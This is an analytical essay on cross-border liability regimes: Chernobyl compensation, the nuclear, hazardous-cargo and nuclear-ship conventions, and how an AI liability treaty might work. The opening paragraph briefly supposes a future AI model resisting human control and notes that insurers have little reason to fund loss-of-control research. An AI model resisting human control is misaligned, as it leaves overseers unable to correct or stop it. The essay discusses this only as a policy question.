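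Trout also expects that preventing smaller catastrophes would make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two have common causes. Better security against model theft might prevent both, but a developer could greatly reduce its insurable losses by blocking criminal customers without learning anything about whether a future model would resist human control. An insurer has good reason to ask developers to block those customers, but little reason to pay for research into loss of control if the resulting disaster would leave nobody to file a claim. That research therefore needs a regulator with the power to stop a model's training or release.

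## Chernobyl and the gaps in nuclear treaty membership

A liability treaty does little for victims if the country with the reactor has not joined it. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. At the time, the Vienna Convention had 9 members and the Paris Convention had 14. The Soviet Union belonged to neither and had no nuclear liability law of its own, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Victims abroad therefore could not claim under either treaty, and they had no insurer to pay them and no court that was required to hear their claims.

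### Who paid for the losses abroad

Most of the damage in western Europe was lost income, because governments banned or restricted farmers' sales of milk, vegetables and meat. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's June 1987 survey, *The Accident at Chernobyl*, collected the sums that governments had paid, set aside or expected to pay.

| Country | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Federal disaster fund | 1.5 billion schillings |
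| West Germany | Atomic Energy Act and hardship payments | more than DM 500 million |
| Italy | Special appropriation | 500 billion lire |
| Sweden | Special allocation from the budget | SKr 250 million |
| Norway | Government grants and farm subsidies | NKr 165 million |
| United Kingdom | Contingency fund | £4.3 million |

In Sweden the fallout affected about 125,000 cows on 6,000 farms, as well as the country's entire reindeer population. Officials expected the farms to recover within a year or two. The problem lasted longer for reindeer because they eat lichen, which grows slowly and stays contaminated for years. If a slaughtered reindeer measured more than 300 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, inspectors rejected the carcass and the government paid the herder its market value.

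Austria estimated its farm losses at 2 billion schillings, so the disaster fund covered about three-quarters of them. Farmers had to find other feed for their cattle because early hay and grass were contaminated.

Britain restricted about 10,000 farms in 1986 and 1987, according to Bellona, an environmental group. Farmers could sell sheep from the restricted areas if they marked the animals so that nobody would slaughter them for food. Marked sheep fetched less, and the government paid the difference. It had paid farmers £12.1 million by the end of 1995, according to Hansard (1996). Most of the money probably went to Wales, where farmers had received more than £8.9 million by April 1998, according to Brady (1998). Nearly 400 British farms were still under restrictions in 2003, according to Moss (2003). Even under the revised nuclear treaties, a farmer who had not sued by 1996 would have had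 no claim for the later years because of the 10-year limit.

West Germany was the only country in the survey to pay under its nuclear liability law. Section 38 of its Atomic Energy Act provided for up to DM 1 billion in public compensation for people in Germany harmed by a foreign nuclear accident, if foreign law would give them much less than German law. The government used lump sums to pay quickly. It also made hardship payments to people the section did not cover, such as vegetable growers and travel agencies that specialised in eastern Europe and faced insolvency. About 300,000 people claimed, and total payments had reached about €238 million by 2010, according to The Local's *Germany still paying for Chernobyl fallout* (2010).

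Section 38 deserves more attention than it gets. It needed no foreign government's consent, and it gave victims a legal right while other countries relied on emergency decisions. Its weakness is that taxpayers in the injured country bear the cost, as they did everywhere else in western Europe.

### Why governments did not sue

The main difficulty was that no other country could make the Soviet Union appear before a court. Fault was less of a problem, since the Soviet Union itself had acknowledged negligent operation of the reactor, as Malone notes in *The Chernobyl Accident*. There was also a precedent in the Trail Smelter case, in which a tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged forests in the American state of Washington. But that tribunal could decide the case because Canada had agreed to it by treaty, and the Soviet Union had made no such agreement.

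Some governments had further reasons to hold back. Britain's agriculture minister said ministers were considering a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then claim against Britain for acid rain. This is a general weakness of claims between states, since a government that wins one sets a precedent that other states can use against it. Swedish officials studied a lawsuit but thought they probably could not bring one. West Germany demanded payment, but the Soviet Union refused to compensate any foreign victim, and no government took the matter further.

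Private victims had even less chance of compensation. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in Italy for $730, and a Belgian farmer announced a suit for $1,500. In Austria, a resident sought damages for injury to health. The headnote of the *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991) lists the obstacles. The claimant relied on Soviet property in Austria to give the courts jurisdiction, but that property included an embassy and a cultural institute, which might be immune from seizure. It was also unclear whether harm felt in Austria was enough when the accident had happened abroad, and whether suing in the Soviet Union would be impossible or unreasonable. The Soviet Union refused to pay foreigners, so the suit brought the claimant no compensation. A convention would have settled the first two points in advance by naming the court and requiring other members to enforce its judgment.

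### Would membership have helped?

Soviet membership in the Vienna Convention would have done little to help western European victims of Chernobyl get compensation, although Vanda Lamm, a Hungarian legal scholar, recalled that some people thought it would have given foreign victims a chance. The treaty generally covered damage only in its member states, and the western European countries with large losses belonged to the Paris Convention or, like Austria, to neither.

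The money would have covered little of the damage in any case. Julia Schwartz, then the Nuclear Energy Agency's head of legal affairs, wrote in 2006 that the Vienna Convention's 1963 minimum, US$5 million in gold, was generally thought to be worth about US$50 million by then. Austria's farm losses alone were more than twice that. A court might also have decided that unsold spinach fell outside the treaty's narrow list of losses.

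Reformers therefore had to connect the two conventions, raise the amounts, and extend coverage to lost income and the cost of precautions. They also had to persuade the countries with reactors to join.

### Four treaties in sixteen years

Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted one convention on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and another on emergency assistance, but they took much longer to act on liability.

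| Reform | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Protocol | September 1988 | April 1992 |
| Revised Vienna Convention | September 1997 | October 2003 |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) | September 1997 | April 2015 |
| Revised Paris and Brussels conventions | February 2004 | January 2022 |

The Joint Protocol links the Paris and Vienna conventions. If a Paris state and a Vienna state have both joined it, victims in one can claim for an accident in the other as though both countries belonged to the same convention. Only one convention governs each accident, normally the one that the reactor's country has joined. That country's courts hear the claims.

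The protocol opens an existing fund to more people without adding money to it, which benefits some countries more than others. Operators in Paris states must now cover at least €700 million, while many Vienna states still need to require only the 1963 minimum. France, Belgium and Switzerland therefore made reservations when they ratified, which are recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database under *Joint Protocol relating to the application of the Vienna Convention*. If a Vienna state caps its own operators' liability, France may limit what a French operator owes victims there to the amount that the Vienna state's law would provide for damage in France. The imbalance may also help explain why France took 25 years from signature to ratify, Belgium 36 and Spain almost 37.

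The 1997 and 2004 revisions raised the liability amounts, widened the list of losses covered and let some victims in non-member states claim compensation. The revised Vienna Convention covers damage wherever it occurs, but a member may exclude damage in non-member states that have nuclear installations and offer no equivalent benefits in return. About 80 states took part in the negotiations, but only 17 belonged to the revised treaty in April 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association. Schwartz thought that many countries found its minimum liability amount too high, and that others may have objected to the range of places and losses it covered.

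The CSC was meant to bring everyone into one system, including countries outside both older conventions. It took almost 18 years to take effect, because its members didn't have enough reactor capacity until Japan joined. Schwartz reported in 2006 that several countries seemed to be waiting for the United States. Members of the Brussels Convention worried that if they joined early, they would owe large contributions after accidents elsewhere, while the few other members could offer little in return.

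The Paris and Brussels revisions took just as long to enter into force. In 2006 Schwartz thought it "reasonably safe to predict" that they would do so in the relatively near future, but they took another sixteen years.

### Principles for countries that join nothing

The International Law Commission had been studying harm from lawful activities since before Chernobyl. In 2006 it adopted eight principles, which need no ratification, on allocating loss when a hazardous activity in one country causes significant damage in another.

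Under the principles, each state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. States should also consider industry-wide funds, and if these measures are not enough, they should ensure that additional money is available. Foreign victims should have remedies at least as prompt and adequate as those for victims at home. The operator is whoever commands or controls the activity at the time of the accident, so identifying it does not depend on a licence or a register. The principles also allow a state to make someone else liable where appropriate, and do not require exclusive liability.

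The principles are close to the nuclear and oil treaties in substance, but nearly all of them are worded as what states "should" do. The United Nations General Assembly commended them to governments without making them binding, and a Swedish herder could not base a lawsuit on them. They do not set amounts, name a single court or require countries to enforce foreign judgments, and these were the main things missing in 1986. In practice, a legislature that wants to protect foreign victims without joining a treaty can use them as a checklist.

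### Who belongs to what in 2026

The World Nuclear Association's April 2026 list and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* show the following about the countries with operating power reactors.

| Main treaty | Countries with operating power reactors |
|---|---|
| Revised Paris Convention | Belgium, Finland, France, Netherlands, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
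| Revised Vienna Convention | Argentina, Belarus, Romania, United Arab Emirates |
| Vienna Convention of 1963 only | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, Mexico, Russia, Slovakia, Ukraine |
| CSC only | Canada, India, Japan, United States |
| None | China, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea |

Argentina, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom belong to the CSC as well.

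The Paris Convention covers 92 of the world's 415 operating reactors, or 22 per cent, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* (2026). The two versions of the Vienna Convention cover about 78, or 19 per cent. The CSC covers the most, with about 180 reactors in September 2023 by the IAEA's count, or roughly two-fifths of the total. The United Kingdom has joined it since then.

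That leaves about a fifth of the world's reactors in countries that have joined none of the conventions, and most of these reactors are in China and South Korea. Their share of generating capacity is probably a little higher, because most Chinese and South Korean reactors are large. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026) notes that China, South Korea and South Africa have national laws similar to the conventions. But a national law does not oblige another country to accept its choice of court or its liability cap. If an accident in South Korea contaminated Japanese fishing grounds, the parties would first have to argue about which court should hear the case, whose law applied and who was liable.

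Counting countries that belong to any treaty also overstates protection. Russia belongs to the 1963 Vienna Convention but not to the Joint Protocol or the CSC, and neighboring Finland belongs to the Paris Convention. No treaty links the two countries, so Finnish victims of a Russian accident would have no more treaty rights than they had in 1986.

The Joint Protocol had 36 members by the end of 2025. All the Paris members have joined except Portugal and the United Kingdom, which signed it in 1988 but have not ratified it. Among the Vienna members with reactors, Argentina, Armenia, Belarus, Brazil, Mexico and Russia have not joined.

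If the Chernobyl accident happened again in Ukraine, compensation would be better than in 1986 but still incomplete. Ukraine has joined the Vienna Convention and, since 2000, the Joint Protocol, so German farmers and Swedish herders could claim in Ukrainian courts. Austrian farmers and British sheep farmers could not rely on either treaty. Ukraine has signed but not ratified the 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention, so its treaty obligations are still limited to the 1963 minimum and a narrower list of losses. The operator would also owe nothing if the accident were directly caused by armed conflict, which is no longer a remote possibility in Ukraine.

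### Britain joins a second system

The CSC took effect for the United Kingdom on 1 January 2026. The UK is the only country that belongs to both the CSC and the Paris Convention. The UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026) says joining the CSC will give "greater confidence to private investors and the nuclear supply chain". It also mentions links with the other CSC members and the extra money available after an accident.

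The order makes sense, given who gains most. A treaty now sends claims by American or Japanese victims of a British accident to a British court and protects the plant's suppliers, which no treaty did before 2026. British victims gain access to a larger fund, and British taxpayers share the cost of accidents in countries such as the United States, Canada, India and Japan.

The CSC doesn't connect Britain to Vienna Convention states that haven't joined it, such as Hungary and Ukraine. Britain could close most of that gap by ratifying the Joint Protocol.

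### Why some countries stay out

Austria has the most carefully reasoned objection. It signed the Brussels Supplementary Convention and its first two amending protocols but never ratified them, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2017). Its parliament rejected legal channeling in 1995, and Hinteregger reports that Austrians also saw the low liability amounts as an unfair privilege for the nuclear industry.

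The treaties would also require Austria to give up control of its victims' claims. Under its 1999 law, Austrian courts can hear claims for any nuclear damage suffered in Austria, wherever the accident happened, and they apply Austrian law. If a victim shows exposure to radiation known to cause their illness, the court presumes that the radiation caused it unless the defendant proves that another cause is more likely. Under the Paris Convention, an Austrian with cancer would have to sue in the reactor's country, under that country's rules on proof. A country with many potential victims and no nuclear power industry can reasonably refuse these terms, but Austrian law cannot make a foreign operator pay.

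Countries with no nuclear installations have a simpler reason to stay out of the Paris Convention. Since its revision took effect in 2022, their victims can claim the first layer of compensation even if their governments haven't joined. Ireland and Luxembourg, for example, are outside the treaty but have this protection if an accident happens in Britain or France. If they joined both Paris and the Brussels Convention, their victims could also claim the upper layers, but their governments would have to help pay for accidents in other countries.

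Austria may not get the same benefit because it has had research reactors, which count as nuclear installations. To qualify, a non-member with an installation must have a nuclear liability law that offers equivalent reciprocal benefits and rests on the same principles as the Paris Convention. Exclusive liability is one of those principles, and Austrian law rejects it. As of April 2026, the Paris members were still discussing how to apply this test.

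Large nuclear countries have different reasons for and against joining. If China or South Korea joined, it would have to compensate foreign victims on fixed terms and, under the CSC, help pay for accidents elsewhere. In return, its own victims would gain rights against foreign operators, and its reactor exporters would have firmer protection from lawsuits. The value of both benefits depends on how many neighbours have joined, so each country has a reason to wait for the others.

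### One accident, four countries

Suppose a reactor in Slovenia has an accident that causes €1.6 billion of damage: €800 million in Slovenia, €400 million in Italy, €200 million in Hungary and €200 million in Austria. Slovenia and Italy belong to the revised Paris and Brussels conventions, and Hungary belongs to the 1963 Vienna Convention. Austria belongs to no nuclear liability convention, while the other three countries have joined the Joint Protocol. Assume that Slovenia requires only the treaty minimum from its operator and that the court divides each layer in proportion to losses.

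If Austria fails the reciprocity test, the first €700 million covers half of the €1.4 billion lost in the other three countries. Slovenian and Italian victims then receive the other half of their losses, €600 million, from the €800 million available in the two upper layers. Hungarian victims have no right to money from those layers, even though €200 million is left over.

If Austria passes the test, its victims share in the first layer, which then covers 43.75 per cent of each loss. The upper layers make up the difference for Slovenia and Italy.

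| Victims in | Loss (€ million) | Paid if Austria fails the test | Paid if Austria passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Italy | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Hungary | 200 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Austria | 200 | 0 | 87.5 |

All of these claims go to a Slovenian court, so Italian and Hungarian farmers both have to sue abroad. The same rules on fault and damage apply to both, but an Italian farmer recovers everything while a Hungarian farmer recovers half or less. Without the Joint Protocol, the reciprocity test would also apply to Hungary, because it has reactors of its own, and Hungarian victims might get nothing.

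The reactor's location also matters, because the French reservation could reduce the Hungarian share if the reactor were in France. For example, if Hungarian law capped compensation for damage in France from a Hungarian accident at €60 million, the French operator could owe Hungarian victims only €60 million in total, instead of €100 million.

If the treaty excludes Austrian victims, they can still sue the Slovenian operator in Austria for the full €200 million. Collecting the money would be much harder, because the operator's insurance would already be committed to the other claims and a Slovenian court might refuse to enforce an Austrian judgment. Both countries are in the European Union, which normally requires its members to enforce each other's judgments, but its rules make an exception for specialised conventions, so lawyers could dispute enforcement for years.

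If Slovenia refused to enforce the judgment, suppliers would lose their conditional protection under Austrian law, and the Austrian victims could sue the company that built the reactor. The treaty bars everyone it covers from bringing such a suit.

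## Liability conventions that stalled

The nuclear treaties that would govern an accident in Slovenia took years to enter into force, and many other liability conventions never do. Adopting a treaty at a diplomatic conference only settles its text. A state takes on the obligations when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has changed national law, and the treaty binds nobody until enough states of the required kind have ratified. Sachs (2008), in *Beyond the Liability Wall*, counts more than a dozen civil liability treaties for cross-border environmental damage, few of which had entered into force. Sachs attributes this to conflicts of interest between rich and poor countries, high transaction costs for low expected benefits, and terms too burdensome for governments to accept.

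Two maritime treaties are good tests of this theory. The treaty on hazardous cargo will take effect 31 years after governments first adopted it, and the treaty on nuclear ships has never taken effect.

### Hazardous cargo

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention extends the oil regime's design to more than 2,000 substances that ships carry, including acids, fertilisers and liquefied gas. Governments adopted it in May 1996 and rewrote it in April 2010.

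Under the HNS Convention, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a cap and must hold state-certified insurance. Above the cap, an HNS Fund pays until total compensation reaches 250 million SDR, or about $360 million, according to IMO (2026). Companies that receive hazardous cargo in member states pay for the Fund, but only after an accident. The treaty covers deaths, injuries and damage from fires and explosions as well as pollution.

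Suppose a chemical tanker explodes in port and causes 300 million SDR of damage, and its owner's liability is capped at 60 million. Under the treaty, the insurer would pay 60 million and the Fund 190 million, so victims would recover 83 per cent of their losses. Without it, they depend on national law and on whether they can find the owner.

The second layer, a fund that would bill companies by the ton, caused most of the trouble because it depended on records of how much cargo each company received. Oil arrives in bulk at a limited number of terminals, but hazardous cargo also travels in drums and containers and may pass through several traders on the way to a factory. IOPC Funds' *HNS Convention Overview* (2018) records that governments ratified the 1996 text without submitting the cargo reports it required. Without those reports, nobody could tell who would pay for the Fund or how much.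 In 2009 the treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed.

The 2010 Protocol dealt with three problems:

- Packaged goods no longer count towards contributions, as the ports association IAPH explains, so governments do not have to track every container. Victims of accidents with packaged goods can still claim, which means that bulk importers may help pay for them.
- For liquefied natural gas, the 1996 text billed whoever held title to the cargo, who might be in a country outside the treaty. The Protocol bills the receiver unless the titleholder agrees to pay.
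- A state must now submit its cargo figures when it ratifies.

The last change stopped governments from joining only on paper, but it also required each one to pass a reporting law and collect data before joining.

### Waiting for the neighbours

To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by twelve states, four of them with at least 2 million units of gross tonnage each on their shipping registers. Companies in the member states also had to receive at least 40 million tonnes a year of cargo covered by the Fund's general account, which excludes cargoes with separate accounts, such as liquefied gas. By October 2024, more than fourteen years after the rewrite, only eight states had ratified: Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway, Slovakia, South Africa and Türkiye. They had reported 19.2 million tonnes for 2023, less than half of what the treaty required.

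The tonnage condition protects early members from high charges. If an accident cost the general account 100 million SDR, shared among receivers by tonnage, those eight states' receivers would have paid about 5.20 SDR a tonne. With the 49.5 million tonnes that twelve states reported for 2025, the charge would fall to about 2 SDR a tonne. Each new member makes joining cheaper for the next, so every government has a reason to let others go first. The oil fund spreads its costs over more than 1.4 billion tons, so its contributors would pay almost thirty times less per ton for the same accident bill than the twelve states' receivers would.

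Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands had a further reason to wait for one another. Hazardous cargo constantly crosses their borders, and a company supplying a German factory can choose between Rotterdam, Antwerp and a German port. If only the Netherlands had joined, importers could have avoided the levy by unloading in Belgium. The levy would probably have been small, roughly $3 a tonne after a rare accident, but competing ports would not have wanted to be the only ones with it.

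*2010 HNS Convention* (IOPC Funds, 2024), a joint paper by the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and Sweden, describes how they solved the problem. In 2017 the European Union had urged its members to ratify. In 2020 the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany promised to ratify at the same time to keep a "level playing field", and Sweden later joined them. All four passed the necessary laws and ran reporting exercises to collect data from importers. They aimed to finish by early summer 2025 but needed almost another year.

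The four countries deposited their ratifications together at a meeting of the IMO's legal committee on 14 April 2026. They had received almost 28 million tonnes of contributing cargo in 2025, more than the eight earlier members combined, according to IMO (2026). The last cargo reports arrived by 29 May, which met the final condition and started an 18-month waiting period that ends on 29 November 2027.

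The paper mentions no disaster that changed anyone's mind. By the governments' own account, the four acted together because of their simultaneous promise, and much of the delay came from setting up national reporting. That account does not explain why they needed ten years after the rewrite to make the promise.

Finland became the thirteenth member in June 2026, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026). No country in East Asia or Latin America has joined. The new Fund will share its London headquarters and its director with the oil funds, which should reduce its start-up costs. Governments have to arrange insurance certificates for an estimated 65,000 ships before November 2027.

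### Nuclear ships and the quarrel over warships

In September 1959 the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, met in Rijeka, Yugoslavia, to draft a liability treaty for nuclear ships. The United States had just launched the *Savannah*, a nuclear-powered cargo and passenger ship, and an American scientific working group predicted about 300 nuclear ships by 1970. Handrlica (2019), in *The Rijeka Draft of a Convention on the Liability of Operators*, calls the draft a "product of legal foresight" because the lawyers tried to settle the rules before any accident.

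Governments adopted the Brussels Convention on the Liability of Operators of Nuclear Ships in May 1962. Like the treaties covering nuclear plants on land, it made the operator strictly and exclusively liable. Because a ship, unlike a plant, can take its reactor into a foreign harbour, the drafters let victims sue in either the licensing state or the country where they suffered the damage.

Governments disagreed most about warships. Nearly all nuclear ships were naval. The United States alone had commissioned 21 nuclear submarines by April 1961, according to *The 1962 Brussels Convention on the Liability of Operators of Nuclear Ships* (Könz, 1963). Excluding warships would have left most of the risk outside the treaty. Opponents of including warships argued that states should deal with each other directly over naval accidents, that a treaty covering warships might seem to legitimise military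 uses of nuclear energy, and that constitutions could prevent a navy from submitting to foreign courts.

Britain led the countries that wanted the convention to cover warships, although its own expert had earlier opposed this. Most Western European, Asian and Latin American delegations agreed, but the United States and the Soviet Union were opposed. The final text covers warships, but under Article X(3) nobody can arrest one over a claim. Only the licensing state's courts can hear the case, so a fisherman harmed by an American submarine would have had to sue in the United States.

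Despite that concession, the United States and the Soviet Union, then the only countries operating nuclear ships, voted against the convention. Of the fifty delegations, 28 voted for it and ten voted against.

### A guarantee worth 88 tonnes of gold

The other dispute was over the cap on liability. The Scandinavian countries, the Soviet Union and Liberia wanted a cap that insurers could cover without help from governments. The United States wanted a high cap regardless of what the insurance market could provide. The conference set the cap at 1.5 billion gold francs per accident, or about $100 million, more than six times the highest amount in the Paris Convention. Insurance experts thought that $50 million of cover might become available within a few years.

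Article III of the *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships* (Tractatenblad, 1968) requires the licensing state to provide the money if the operator's insurance falls short of the liability cap. A government therefore risked paying tens of millions of dollars to victims in another country because a private ship flew its flag. The Scandinavian delegations abstained from the final vote mainly because of the high cap.

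The cap also rises with the price of gold, because it is set at the value of about 88 tonnes (2.84 million ounces) of gold on the day of payment. That is about $100 million at the official 1962 price of $35 an ounce, but would be over $11 billion at $4,000 an ounce. Governments could hardly revive the old text without changing this clause.

### One missing ratification

Under Article XXIV, the 1962 convention needs only two ratifications to enter into force, but one must come from a licensing state, meaning a country that operates a nuclear ship or has authorised one under its flag. Portugal ratified in 1968, the Netherlands in 1974 and Lebanon in 1975, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships*. Madagascar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria acceded. None of these six states had a nuclear ship, so the licensing-state requirement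 was not met.

From 1968, any country with a nuclear ship could have brought the treaty into force alone. The warship clause probably kept the United States and the Soviet Union out, as is often argued, but it cannot explain why West Germany never ratified. West Germany had a nuclear cargo ship, the *Otto Hahn*, and no nuclear navy. It signed the convention in 1974 and even cited it as a reason for changing its own liability law. Britain had fought to include warships and was about to have its own nuclear submarine, but it did not sign.

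These governments had little to gain from ratifying. Article XVII lets a member refuse entry to a nuclear ship even if the ship fully complies with the convention. An owner therefore still had to negotiate with each port's government, and those negotiations could settle liability too.

The United States signed the first such agreement for the *Savannah* with Greece in June 1962, a month after the Brussels conference. West Germany signed agreements for the *Otto Hahn* with the Netherlands, Liberia, Portugal, Argentina and Brazil. The Dutch and Liberian agreements both capped liability at DM 400 million, but the Dutch one sent all claims to a court in The Hague, while the Liberian one gave victims a choice of courts. The agreements with Argentina and Brazil adopted the Brussels rules, so parts of the convention applied to real voyages although it was never in force. The *Otto Hahn* also called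 at ports in Morocco, Iran, Mauritania, Senegal and Togo without any agreement.

Bilateral deals were slow, and Könz notes that liability was one of the hardest issues in the *Savannah* talks with Western European countries. Such deals were still reasonable for one or two ships but would have been a serious burden for a fleet of 300. That fleet never appeared. The *Savannah* needed a crew a third larger than a comparable oil-fired ship and carried far less cargo than many competitors. The US government, which owned the ship, retired it in 1972. Handrlica counts only four nuclear merchant ships that ever operated. The Soviet nuclear icebreakers lasted much longer, but they needed no treaty because they did not visit foreign ports.

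### New designs in 2026

Shipping companies are interested in reactors again because they need a replacement for oil. In June 2026 the classification society Lloyd's Register gave approval in principle, an early opinion on a concept, to a car carrier with a molten salt reactor. The American Bureau of Shipping approved a reactor concept for a cargo ship (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear-powered ship conceptual designs approved*, 2026). A Korean container ship design has also passed this stage. Lloyd's Register has since published full classification rules for nuclear ships (World Nuclear News, *Lloyd's Register approves new rules for nuclear for maritime*, 2026).

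If one of these ships leaked radiation in a foreign port, no liability convention in force would cover the victims. The Paris and Vienna conventions exclude reactors that power ships. The marine insurers' association IUMI (2026) adds that almost all marine policies exclude nuclear risks and that ports may restrict entry. It reports that in January 2026 a group set up by the IMO's legal committee recommended considering a new liability regime for nuclear-powered commercial ships.

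In April, the committee widened its work on new fuels to include "technologies" so that it could consider nuclear propulsion. But it did not discuss the substance, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. There may be plenty of time, since Morgan thinks nuclear ships could be decades away from trading between ports (*Nuclear Ships Just Cleared Three Design Reviews*, 2026).

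A new text could leave warships out, since the present interest is in merchant ships. The guarantee would be harder to settle. Many merchant ships fly the flag of a country with few ties to their owners, and a small country would take an enormous risk by promising to cover whatever the insurers did not.

### Four treaties that stayed on paper and two that did not

| Treaty | Hazard | Who is liable | Cap | In force |
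|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods, 1989 | Transport by road, rail and inland waterway | Carrier | Yes | No |
| Lugano, 1993 | Activities dangerous to the environment | Operator | No | No |
| Basel Protocol, 1999 | Hazardous waste crossing borders | Exporter, then disposer | Yes | No |
| Kyiv Protocol, 2003 | Industrial accidents affecting shared rivers and lakes | Operator | Yes | No |
| Bunkers, 2001 | Fuel oil from ships | Shipowner | Existing shipping limits | Since 2008 |
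| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur, 2010 | Genetically modified organisms | Operator | Left to national law | Since 2018 |

The Kyiv Protocol shows how governments can misdiagnose a failure to ratify treaties as a gap in what the treaties cover. Before negotiating it, governments commissioned a study, *Existing international legal instruments on civil liability applicable to water-related incidents* (Horbach, 2001). It found that existing conventions already covered many industrial accidents that pollute rivers, but that more than half of the conventions were not in force. The broadest, the Lugano Convention, covered pipelines, waste, genetically modified organisms and gradual pollution. Governments could have ratified the existing conventions, but they negotiated the Protocol instead, and it also stalled.

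Nine countries signed the Lugano Convention and none ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage*. Its breadth probably contributed to this. It exposed almost every hazardous industry to strict liability without a cap, so many industries had a reason to oppose it.

The Bunkers Convention required much less. It covers a familiar kind of spill, relies on insurance that most shipowners already bought, and has no second fund, so governments don't have to count cargo. A new member can immediately demand proof of insurance from foreign ships entering its ports, even if few other countries have joined. The convention also makes the ship's manager and operator liable alongside its registered owner, so it succeeded without channeling claims to a single party.

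The Bunkers Convention covers only "hydrocarbon mineral oil". The HNS Convention will cover ammonia or methanol carried as cargo, but neither treaty covers them when ships use them as fuel. Eleven governments and four maritime organisations reported such gaps to the IMO's legal committee in a January paper (IMO, 2026). The committee is now considering whether to amend the Bunkers Convention or write a new treaty.

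The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol avoided most of the usual disputes by leaving the contested questions to national law. It requires each member to have an authority that can order an operator to prevent or repair damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms. If the operator does nothing, the authority can do the work and recover the cost. The protocol has no international liability cap, compensation fund or rule on which courts hear claims. This made it easy to join, but a farmer with a cross-border claim gains little from it. The United States, the largest grower of genetically modified crops, is not a member.

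### How well Sachs's explanations fit

The conflict between rich and poor countries that Sachs describes explains little about why these conventions stalled. All nine signatories of the Lugano Convention are European, and the HNS Convention was held up in the last years of its delay by wealthy European port states that had not yet ratified it. In the dispute over nuclear warships, Britain and most of Western Europe sided with Asian and Latin American governments against the two superpowers. The split was between countries that owned nuclear ships and countries that expected them in their ports. The Basel Protocol fits Sachs's explanation better, since poorer countries wanted protection from waste that richer countries exported.

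Heavy burdens and low expected benefits explain much more. Joining the HNS Convention meant passing new laws and collecting data for years, in return for compensation after an accident that might never happen. The nuclear ships convention offered shipping nations even less, because they could obtain port access without it. The success of the Bunkers Convention supports this explanation, since it was easy to join and early members benefited at once.

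The HNS Convention's onerous original terms discouraged states from joining, but easing them was not enough. In 2010 governments removed the provisions they had found most difficult, and then took another sixteen years to meet the conditions for the convention's entry into force.

A government can want a treaty, find its terms acceptable and still lose by joining before its neighbours. Simpler terms do not by themselves remove this problem, which could be called a transaction cost. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands needed a common date for joining. The nuclear ships convention did not have this problem after 1968, because one more government could have brought it into force by joining, but no government with nuclear ships thought it worthwhile.

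## Getting states to join and enforce an AI convention

The nuclear ships convention never took effect because the countries with nuclear ships stayed out. An AI convention would similarly depend on the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters and most of their assets.

Suppose an American developer's model causes €3 billion of damage in the European Union, and courts there award victims the whole sum. The developer has €400 million of assets in Europe and refuses to pay more. Victims collect 13 per cent of their losses and must ask American courts to enforce the rest. If the United States had joined a convention, its courts would have to enforce the judgment up to the developer's liability cap. If the developer were a Chinese company that had published its model's weights and owned nothing in Europe, victims would collect nothing without China's help.

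### What governments have agreed so far

No government or international organisation appears to have formally proposed an AI liability convention, though researchers have come a little closer. Tran maps the options but proposes no specific design because the political barriers are so high. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a conditional treaty on AI safety. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, calls for a broad treaty to share AI's benefits, reduce its severe risks and make decisions about it legitimate, but does not include compensation among the treaty's aims.

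The nearest existing text is the first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires "accessible and effective remedies", but only for violations of human rights. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), each country meets this duty by applying its existing human rights procedures. Governments must also ensure that people can get enough information to challenge a decision that relied on AI, and can complain to an authority. These remedies could help somewhom a faulty system wrongly refused asylum, but would do little for a factory that lost three days of production in a blackout.

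Article 9, on accountability, comes closer to addressing liability. According to the explanatory report, a country's measures "may include" civil liability, so a country can comply without changing its liability law. The treaty does not require insurance, create a fund or decide which court hears a foreign victim's claim. Governments also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

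The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, so it still needed four more ratifications, including at least three by member states.

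### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In November the two leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreements do not address compensation. After Chernobyl, governments also started with communication, agreeing within months to notify each other of accidents but taking decades to reform liability.

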